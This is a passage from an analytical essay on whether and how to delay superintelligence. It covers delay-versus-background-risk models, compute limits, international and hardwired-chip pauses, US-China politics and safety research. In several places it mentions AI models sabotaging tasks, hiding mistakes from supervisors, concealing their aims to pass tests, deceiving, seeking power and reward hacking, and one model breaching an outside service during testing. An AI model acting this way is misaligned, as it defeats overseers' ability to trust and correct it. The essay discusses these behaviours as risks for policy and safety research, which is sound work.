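This arithmetic is only illustrative. It treats a safe superintelligence as the end of all other dangers, although Carlsmith thinks the years after its arrival could still be dangerous. If so, waiting adds less risk than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that a halt works, that it ends at the right time and that the background risk is its only downside. It leaves out the harm a halt might do to freedom, prosperity or the balance of power between countries.

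The test is harder to pass when the risk is already small. At *P* = 1% and *m* = 0.1%, another year has to remove about 0.1 percentage points, or a tenth of the remaining risk. Carlsmith complains that advocates of restraint sometimes treat a 1% risk as reason enough to stop, without asking how quickly research would reduce it.

### Bostrom's model of the best delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait to develop superintelligence if they care only about how long and how well people now alive will live. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die without radical advances in medicine, so never developing it isn't safe either.

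His first model leaves out timing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch their yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, so launching at once raises life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This limit is high mostly because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

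Bostrom then considers delaying superintelligence while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, it is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The table shows some of the delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that maximize life expectancy.

| Yearly fall, as a share of current risk | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 99% |
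|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In most cases the best delay is less than ten years. A long delay is best only when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. If research moves very fast, a long delay is unnecessary, and if it barely moves, waiting does little to lower the risk.

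The break-even condition explains why the rate matters more than the starting level. If the risk falls continuously at rate *r*, it falls by *rP* a year, and waiting stops being worthwhile when *rP* = *m*(1 − *P*). Solving for *P* gives

*P*\* = *m*/(*m* + *r*).

The starting risk does not appear in this formula. With Bostrom's background risk of 2.5% a year and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk annually, people should launch once the remaining risk falls to about 19%, whether it began at 50% or 99%. They would wait six and a half years longer if it began at 99%. If research removed 50% of the remaining risk annually, the difference would be just one year.

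These results depend heavily on the model's other assumptions when research is slow, but much less when it is fast. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its level each year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best delay becomes 29 years. It returns to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, then rises to 4.4 years if people also care less about each additional year of a very long life. When research halves the risk every year, the best delay stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes.

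Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, because they can learn only so much from weaker ones. In one of his scenarios, AI capable enough to launch is five years away, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year until then. Once that AI exists, the rate is 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. The first 1.3 years with the real system cut the risk by almost half, compared with about 13% for the same amount of time beforehand. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts for those 1.3 years, and if it starts at 80%, three years.

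This is a reason to prefer a late halt, as Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap does. By the same reasoning, Bostrom finds that with a starting risk of 50%, if people could shorten the five years before that AI exists as well as choose the length of the pause, they would do best to hurry and launch about 11 months earlier than they otherwise would have. Few advocates of a halt would accept that conclusion. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He chose the rates in these scenarios to illustrate a pattern, and without the burst of progress there would be much less reason to hurry.

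### Whose deaths count

Carlsmith replies that leaving future people out of such a decision is a glaring moral omission. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, while a few years of delay would harm them very little. For somebody who gives those generations great weight, the relevant background risk is the 0.1% chance of some other existential catastrophe, and the many individual deaths during the delay matter less.

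He also thinks Bostrom's figure of 2.5% a year is too high even for people now alive, but says he hasn't fully worked out why the two of them differ. It is probably because the figures measure different things. About 0.75% of the world's people die in a given year. The 2.5% is one divided by the 40 years the average person has left, so it includes later decades when people now alive will be older and much more likely to die. Using 2.5% for every year therefore overstates the risk of death in the first years of a delay about threefold. Using 0.75% understates the risk over several decades, since it implies that the average person has another 133 years to live. Most proposals are for a delay of only a few years, and for that length Carlsmith's 0.75% is the better figure.

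The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that the risk starts at 70% and research removes 10% of what remains each year. The formula above gives these results:

| Background risk per year | Risk at which to stop waiting | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | 19% | 12 |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, individual deaths) | 7% | 22 |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, existential catastrophes) | 1% | 41 |

The longer waits should not be taken literally. People would age during a 22-year wait, so waiting would be worse for them than the table shows, and research might run out of easy progress long before year 41. But at all three background rates, someone who accepts these assumptions should want to wait more than a decade.

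Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised related objections. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. For instance, they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but noted that although concern for one's children favors a later launch, concern for one's parents favors an earlier one. Another reader argued that the moral framework had settled the answer in advance, since people should of course gamble heavily on AI if only the present generation matters and only AI can make it nearly immortal. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, not endorsing it, and that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people.

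Another objection is that survival might be worse than death if a few people used AI to dominate everyone else. The models omit this outcome. Including it would strengthen the case against launching too early, but also the case against any halt that put one government or company in control.

Carlsmith thinks the risk might fall by at least one percentage point a year at first, and then by more than 0.1 points a year for some time. If so, someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term survival would wait longer than someone who cares only about people alive now.

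### A steep curve or a flat one

A high risk of catastrophe can fall quickly or slowly, depending on how much of it is time-limited. For example, two hypothetical forecasters both start at 70% and expect research to remove 30% of the remaining time-limited risk each year. The first thinks 60 of the 70 percentage points are time-limited and the other 10 would remain however long the same research went on. The second thinks 10 are time-limited and 60 would remain.

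| Added years | Mostly time-limited | Mostly difficulty-limited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 39% | 65% |
| 4 | 24% | 62% |
| 8 | 13% | 61% |

The first forecaster estimates that the first added year would lower the risk by 18 points, and the second estimates three. Most of the benefit comes early in both estimates, so someone who has already obtained four years should be willing to give up less for the next four.

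Both forecasters should want a long delay if its only downside is a background risk of 0.75% a year. Each additional year passes the break-even test for ten years in the first case and for seven in the second. The second forecaster's risk is still above 60%, so they have little to lose by waiting, and even small improvements are worth having. Waiting fails the test from the first year only if the curve is completely flat, as Person B's is over four years.

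The test is also easy to pass for people who don't know which curve is right. Suppose someone is almost certain that the curve is flat but gives the first forecaster's view a 2% chance of being right. The expected benefit of one added year is then 2% of 18 points, or 0.36 points, which is still above the 0.225 points that the test requires at a risk of 70%.

Deaths during a delay are therefore a weak argument against a short halt for anyone who starts from a high estimate. The side effects of a halt are a stronger argument, and they can lead the two forecasters to different conclusions. Bostrom lists many possible side effects. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. Development may move to military projects or to less careful countries, or a government may need a dangerously powerful apparatus to enforce the halt. If a four-year halt has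 some chance of ruining the future as badly as misaligned AI would, then, allowing for a background risk of 0.75%, the first forecaster should accept the halt as long as that chance is below about 59%, and the second only if it is below about 18%.

The year-by-year test can also give the wrong answer. If the decisive research has to happen in sequence, the risk may hardly move for decades and then fall quickly. If Person B's research would take 40 years and then remove all of the risk, every year before the last would fail the test because the risk wouldn't fall that year. But even at Bostrom's 2.5% annual chance of dying, a person would have a 37% chance of living through the 40 years to a safe launch, against a 30% chance of surviving a launch today. B should therefore choose between the full 40-year delay and no delay.

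An extra year can raise the risk as well as lower it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) separates two sources of risk that Bostrom described in an earlier book. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model with unknown properties. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. If developers make the same advances more slowly, they take the same number of steps but are exposed to state hazard for longer, so a slowdown lowers the total risk only if safety research improves enough in that time to offset the extra exposure. A pause adds no step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard of existing models continues.

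### What could measure the curve

Some models assume that an added year lowers the risk a great deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a study of competing AI companies, assumes that the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% if every company pauses for 12 months at the start. That 35-point drop is more than 180 times what the break-even test requires at a background risk of 0.75%. In one version of the model, coordination extends development from three years at full speed to seven, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 4%. These results show what coordination could achieve if a year of research is that productive, but they aren't evidence that it is, because the 75% and 40% are assumptions.

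Gan focuses on this uncertainty. In Gan's model, a regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1% and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed rate, each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company puts all its computing power into safety, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

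If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the same work would take about 34 months, and no division of the computing power could keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57% of the assumed rate. Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, which could easily be off by a factor of two. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Amodei argues that current models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but says it doesn't give a regulator a figure on which to base a rule.

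Researchers could partly estimate how much each added year would lower the risk by tracking known faults. For each new generation of models, they might record how long researchers must work to halve the frequency of harmful behaviors, such as sabotaging a task or hiding a mistake from a supervisor. If the halving time stayed short as models became more capable, that would be some evidence that risk falls steeply with added time. If it lengthened with every generation, that would suggest that added time lowers the risk only slightly. The measurement would have two serious weaknesses. Models might learn to pass the tests, and nobody knows how the frequency of small failures in today's models relates to the chance of a takeover by later ones.

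Pauses like those companies have already taken could also help measure what extra time achieves. Before a delay like Anthropic's six weeks, a company could list the safety problems it expected to solve in that time, then let outsiders compare the list with the results. Six weeks is too short to reveal much about slow conceptual research, but the comparison could show whether any of the extra time goes into safety or whether staff use it to prepare the next training run.

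Forecasters could also estimate the risk for several lengths of delay while holding everything else fixed, including who does the research, how much computing power they have and how careful they are. Comparing these estimates would show whether two people who disagree about a halt expect different benefits from it or weigh the same benefits differently. The estimates would still be opinions, but later events could show whose to trust.

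People may not need to know the curve in advance if they can keep testing while they wait. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its actual risk. At first, people don't know which of seven levels, from 1% to 99%, that risk is. They launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario with five years to go, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk at launch by only 1.5 points.

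People can use such tests to decide when to stop waiting, but only if a dangerous system fails them about as often as assumed in the model. A system that concealed its aims could pass the tests, which could lead people to launch it early.

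## Whether enough time can be gained before it is needed

People who believe an extra year would make AI much safer still need a way to get it. AI companies have voluntarily slowed down a few times, but only for weeks. A halt lasting years would require government action, and Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

### What the proposed delays would gain

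Amodei's suggested speed limit would keep a new model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project modeled the effect, and in their median result the limit delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, provided the company kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over the research.

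These medians come from wide distributions. Lifland also describes the assumptions behind the 60- to 90-day figures as generous, because the modeled rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. Under that version, a company could introduce a series of small improvements without waiting, so a real rule would probably gain less time than the modeled one.

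The wait delays the later milestone more because the delays add up. Each model joins the research late, so its successor arrives late and then has to wait as well.

In the same modeling, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run gains only two or three days. The company makes up about 95% of the time because its staff keep improving their algorithms and can use the results in the postponed run. A 14-day wait is shorter, but it takes the company's best model away from research, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in research.

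Person A would need much more time than any of this provides. With two years left, A is a year short of the three-year case, and the 60- to 90-day rule provides about a sixth of that year. Even that delay could still be worthwhile. At a 70% risk and a background risk of 0.75% a year, a two-month delay has to lower the 70% risk by only about 0.04 percentage points to make up for the deaths that occur during it.

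### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies can put into better models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four rules, from the easiest to introduce to the hardest:

1. Companies temporarily stop making their frontier models more capable. A government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers.
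2. Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power, say, on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research. They publish the code and results of that research, with a few exceptions.
3. Companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Companies keep the risk from their AI below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors.

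A government would choose the second rule or the third, not both. The second would leave at most 5% of a company's computing power for private work on better models. Auditors checking these shares wouldn't have to decide whether a given experiment counts as safety research, because a company has little reason to use the quarter set aside for published work to make discoveries that its rivals could then copy.

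Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling the best rule in principle. It would reward a company for switching to a safer but less efficient design, which a limit on computing power doesn't do. But it would take longer to prepare, and a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it, since estimates of risk are so subjective. They therefore prefer computing limits to rules based on safety cases partly because time is short. If governments had several years to train assessors, Lifland and colleagues might well prefer rules based on safety cases.

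The time that a limit on computing power would gain is hard to estimate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a simple model in which the growth of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would double every eight months instead of every four, and a year's progress would take two years. The model assumes that researchers need ever more computing power for experiments to keep improving their algorithms, which the paper acknowledges is contestable. This assumption rules out a loop in which AI improves its own software without additional chips. Many people with short timelines expect such a loop, and if they are right, the limit would gain less time than the model implies. Rodriguez (2026) compares such a limit to rationing a car's fuel, which slows the car only until engineers build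 a more efficient engine.

Lifland and colleagues believe the American government could impose limits like these today with essentially no further preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no existing law lets the government do so. Agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and no statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or how companies divide their computing power. The reader thought the legislative process was too slow for the timelines under discussion. An auditor could begin checking a computing limit fairly soon after it became law, but that would not speed up its passage.

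### Pausing alone

A company can pause its own development without a law requiring it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI had found its new model, Astra, to be extremely good at hacking, and wanted to tighten its security and run more tests. In September OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

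Each week of the September pause probably delayed OpenAI more than postponing a training run by a week would have, because staff could not use their best AI agents to make up the time. But if a competitor is a few weeks behind, a long pause at OpenAI delays the arrival of dangerous AI by a few weeks at most, because the competitor would then build it first.

Competitors also gain customers, investors and researchers while a company holds back. Rodriguez expects the disadvantage of holding back to grow as AI takes over AI research. Today a company that pauses for a month lets its competitors get about a month ahead. A competitor that had fully automated its research might do several months' worth in that time, and would keep speeding up. Since 2025, OpenAI has allowed for this pressure in its safety framework, under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk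 system without similar safeguards.

Voluntary pauses have achieved more as safety work than as delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's postponed training run freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has also put off full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones. The number of fixes doesn't show how many of the issues were serious, but if even a few could have let somebody steal a model, the six-week postponement was useful even though it barely slowed AI progress.

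The same limits apply to a country that pauses alone. MIRI researchers estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, and that during a pause they would have worse algorithms and models to steal, which might extend the six months somewhat.

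### A halt by international agreement

The six-month estimate comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This is the draft behind Plan S, the stricter of the two international deals that the AI Futures Project favors. Scher and colleagues think that even a joint American and Chinese halt would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. So they propose that the two countries lead a coalition, bring in nearly every other state and stop the rest from building superintelligence.

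The central rule limits the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The coalition would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones alone. The limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the permitted computation. People could keep using existing models.

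To enforce the limit, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, while officials at the few companies that make the chips would track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (widely used Nvidia chips, 16 of which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At least at first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the monitored chips to check that they were running old models and not training new ones.

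The coalition would also restrict research into better AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview them and encourage their colleagues to report violations. If a country outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

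The halt could last decades. Conditions for ending it might include a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten.

Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse. They also admit that nobody can predict how well inspections and enforcement would prevent secret state projects. If leaders came to suspect such a project, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first. Because the plan leaves existing chips in place, a country that openly broke the agreement could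 resume large training runs quickly. Scher and colleagues think a country without those chips and the factories that make them might take a decade or more to build what it needed.

The plan's most urgent weakness is that it gets worse with delay. Scher and colleagues thought it would probably work if governments adopted it soon after it was written. They wanted to stop before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of AI research, because after that a country could make progress by running the models it already had. Inspectors would then have to check what people used AI for as well as what they trained, which would be much more intrusive. Much of what they wanted to prevent has already happened. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers.

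### Building the pause into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a roughly ten-year "hardwired pause" that would depend less on watching how people use their chips. Manufacturers would stop making AI chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but lack some operations that training needs. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

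Some inference-only chips would have a single approved model built into their circuits. Three members of the group explain in an article for Mint that such chips already exist but sell poorly because each new model makes them obsolete. The chips would be a better investment during a pause on new models, so chip companies and AI companies could keep earning money from AI while the pause lasted. That ought to make the proposal easier to accept than one that only takes chips away.

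A few governments could impose the change because advanced chips depend on so few companies. The Dutch company ASML supplies all of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. China has tried hard to build a complete supply chain of its own, but William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician in the group, says it hasn't come close.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Governments would have to find them, register them and check that nobody was training on them until the new chips had replaced them. Fithian thinks this is feasible because anyone cheating would need so many chips. Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, and he says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. He also points out that companies report chip purchases to the tax authorities to claim deductions.

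Tax records show who bought a chip but not necessarily where it is now. American officials investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, for months on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted trade with the company only on November 23, after newspapers had made the case a scandal. Losing small numbers of chips to smuggling would not defeat a pause if cheating took 100,000 chips, but it would matter much more if a few thousand were enough.

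The group studied only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause and can check on each other. It warns that a few developers could become monopolists because nobody else could train a competing model, and that leaders may lack the patience to maintain the agreement.

If a hardwired pause lasted until the old chips had been replaced, it would be safer to end than most other halts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress afterwards only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. Kokotajlo's Plan A lets chips accumulate, which makes catching up easy unless the parties destroy them. After several years of a hardwired pause, developers would have few chips they could use to catch up. In the first year or two they would still have nearly all their old chips, so a pause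 that collapsed that early would gain little more time than its own length.

### Why better algorithms shorten a halt

Neither plan can rely on counting chips forever. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls to about a third each year as researchers improve their methods. If a training run needs *N* chips today, then after *t* years of such progress a run with the same result needs

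*N* / 3<sup>*t*</sup> chips.

If all chips are treated as alike, somebody could train a model that now needs 100,000 chips on about 1,200 after four years and on 15 after eight. The draft agreement lets anyone keep 16 chips without monitoring. The table shows how the time changes with the speed of progress.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 16 chips are enough |
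|---|---|---|
| Half the historical trend | 1.7-fold | 16 |
| Historical trend | 3-fold | 8 |
| Twice the trend | 9-fold | 4 |
| Three times the trend | 27-fold | 2.7 |

A cheat could succeed well before these dates by hiding a few hundred chips, or by training longer on fewer. However, reproducing today's best model is less dangerous than building a much better one, which would need more chips. The calculation also assumes that research continues at a steady pace without large training runs. That is uncertain, because researchers often need such runs to learn whether a new method works at scale.

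Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt, or an approach to AI that needs far less computing power than current methods, could make a safe limit unsafe with little warning.

This is why the draft agreement restricts research as well as chips, even though its drafters dislike doing so. The proposal for a hardwired pause likewise says that the pause's length depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. At the historical pace, a pause based only on chips would be at risk of failing before its ten years were up, although the gradual disappearance of training chips would help. If AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms, the time could be much shorter. Inference-only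 chips can't train new models, but they can run an AI that proposes better training methods, which somebody with hidden training chips could then test.

A halt of more than a few years therefore requires some control over research, which Carlsmith considers the hardest part to detect. Controls on chips might be enough for Person A's four years if they started soon.

### Laws and talks against the deadline

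The measures that gain the most time also need the most agreement:

| Measure | Estimated gain | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait before new models do AI research | About 2 months | The American government |
| American pause | About 6 months | The American government |
| Joint pause, not enforced on others | A couple of years | The United States and China |
| Hardwired pause | About 10 years | The United States, China and countries that supply chipmakers |
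| Draft international agreement | Possibly decades | Nearly every country |

The gains are not strictly comparable. The first is a delay to automated AI research, while the estimates for the two pauses are how long the next developer would take to catch up. The last two rows give the durations the proposals aim for if governments adopt them and they work.

American law may not change much before a superhuman AI researcher arrives, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord with President Donald Trump in September, but companies can follow it without slowing down. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as consisting largely of measures such as safety audits.

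The November elections made legislation more likely. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote. But AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to put into law. They still disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state rules.

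Trump's position may matter more than the Democratic majorities. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, which his administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. But Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that after meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November, Trump said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. If he vetoed a law, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, including roughly 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

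Of the bills introduced so far, the AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to providing a way to slow or stop AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would make the largest developers keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July, and in late November it was still in committee.

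The department would have 90 days after enactment to issue its rules. If the bill became law in March 2027, the rules would be due in June, midway through the year the AI Futures Project expects the superhuman AI researcher. Zvi's forecast would leave more time, and the Forecasting Research Institute's much later dates would leave plenty.

The bill also has a gap that matters for recursive self-improvement, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A model that a company used only in its own research might likewise fall outside the law, even though it could be the one that speeds up AI development and leaves everyone less time to prepare.

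Some campaigners want a halt because lawmaking is slow. AP reports that a new group, Irreplaceable, has begun campaigning to halt all frontier development, using the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as its model. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. But Congress would probably have to pass a law to make the pause compulsory. A short law that stops frontier development for a few months might be easier to draft than a permanent system of regulation, but the same president would normally have to sign it.

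The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but not on slowing its development. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new dialogue would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but it was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When Trump and Xi met on November 19, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this.

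These are useful first steps, and the staged version of Scher and colleagues' agreement also begins with transparency and confidence-building. But two months were not enough to get a hotline working, and a treaty that puts inspectors in data centers would be far more complicated. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

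Governments can move much faster after a shock, as the United States did after September 11. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause but could change within months if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled important infrastructure. The public may already be ready for some restraint. In a September poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Officials who wanted to act after a shock would still need to know where the chips are and how to verify a pause, which takes preparation.

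Waiting for the shock is also risky, because governments may no longer be able to restrain AI by the time they decide to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies three main ways this could happen: AI hardware could spread to too many places, algorithms could improve until small amounts of hardware were enough, or a company could release a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has arrived, so Barnett recommends early measures that keep restraint possible and impose fairly small burdens today. American policy has not consistently kept that option open. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China.

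In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a pause could come too early, because nobody can predict the critical period well enough to time one. A pause that ends before this period may add little time during it, or even shorten it. felipecalerof therefore prefers limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more, such as computing caps that rise at an adjustable rate. This is compatible with Barnett's advice, because a government can count chips and pass the necessary laws now without deciding when to use them. With a deadline of about a year, governments would probably need to prepare now to have such limits ready in time.

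### Would a rival hold back?

Even a government that could stop its own companies might not do so if it expected its rival to race. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If we also assume that each side is equally likely to win when both race, the risk in that case is 55%.

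Let *q* be the chance that the rival will hold back. A leader who cares only about avoiding extinction should hold back too if

10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) < 50*q* + 55(1 − *q*),

which is true whenever *q* is above 11%. Such a leader could be fairly sure that the rival would race and still do better to hold back, because holding back removes 40 points of risk if the rival does the same and adds only five if the rival races.

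Leaders also care about who runs the world afterwards. Suppose they value extinction at 0 and survival under their own country's leadership at 100. The table shows how confident in the rival they need to be, depending on how they value the other outcomes.

| Value of a shared world | Value of a world led by the rival | Hold back if the rival's chance of holding back is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 11% |
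| 75 | 50 | 46% |
| 50 | 0 | Never hold back |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 50 and holding back is worth 45. If the rival races, racing is worth 25 and holding back is worth nothing. Both countries therefore race and get 25 each, although each would get 45 if both held back. The risks are the same in every row, so whether holding back is the better choice depends partly on how much each side dreads the other's victory.

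Carlsmith argues that racing could be a mistake even against a rival who races. If the two countries' safety efforts can fail for different reasons, a second project adds to the danger from the first. But he warns that leaders may act irrationally, and that those who doubt the danger may not even want a joint halt.

American leaders' statements suggest this is a serious obstacle. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States must stay ahead. Both may believe that the United States would win a race, which would make racing more attractive than it is in the example, where the odds are even. Xi has spoken of the danger more directly. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency quoted him as telling Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains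 under human control". This statement doesn't show he would accept inspectors or give up the chance to catch up.

Each side may also suspect the other's motives for proposing a halt. When Anthropic called for companies to slow or pause frontier development in June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Chinese officials who think American calls for restraint are meant to protect American companies would give *q* a low value.

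Verification could raise *q*, which is why both long-halt proposals emphasize it so heavily. Fithian's group assumes that neither country trusts the other and that each will pause only if it can check on the other. The group also argues that countries will be in a repeated game, where the gains from cheating now may be smaller than the later losses from a broken agreement. This reasoning works for most treaties, but a country that secretly built a controllable superintelligence first might not have to worry about later rounds. Inspectors would have to catch a violation while there was still time to stop it. A large training run now needs hundreds of thousands of chips, which would give inspectors months to notice it, but each improvement in algorithms would shorten that time.

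## Whether near-term safety methods work well enough

If governments and companies gain little time, they will have to rely on the safety methods that exist when dangerous systems arrive. Results from 2026 suggest that current methods are fairly good at reducing faults that researchers can define and measure. They are less reliable with models that can detect testing or that do more of their reasoning where researchers can't see it. It is harder to determine whether these methods can help with much more capable AI, because nobody can yet test them on it.

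### Automated research on known faults

Some of the best evidence that near-term safety methods work well enough comes from a project at Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models. The faults included deception, power seeking, agreeing with a user's false belief, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

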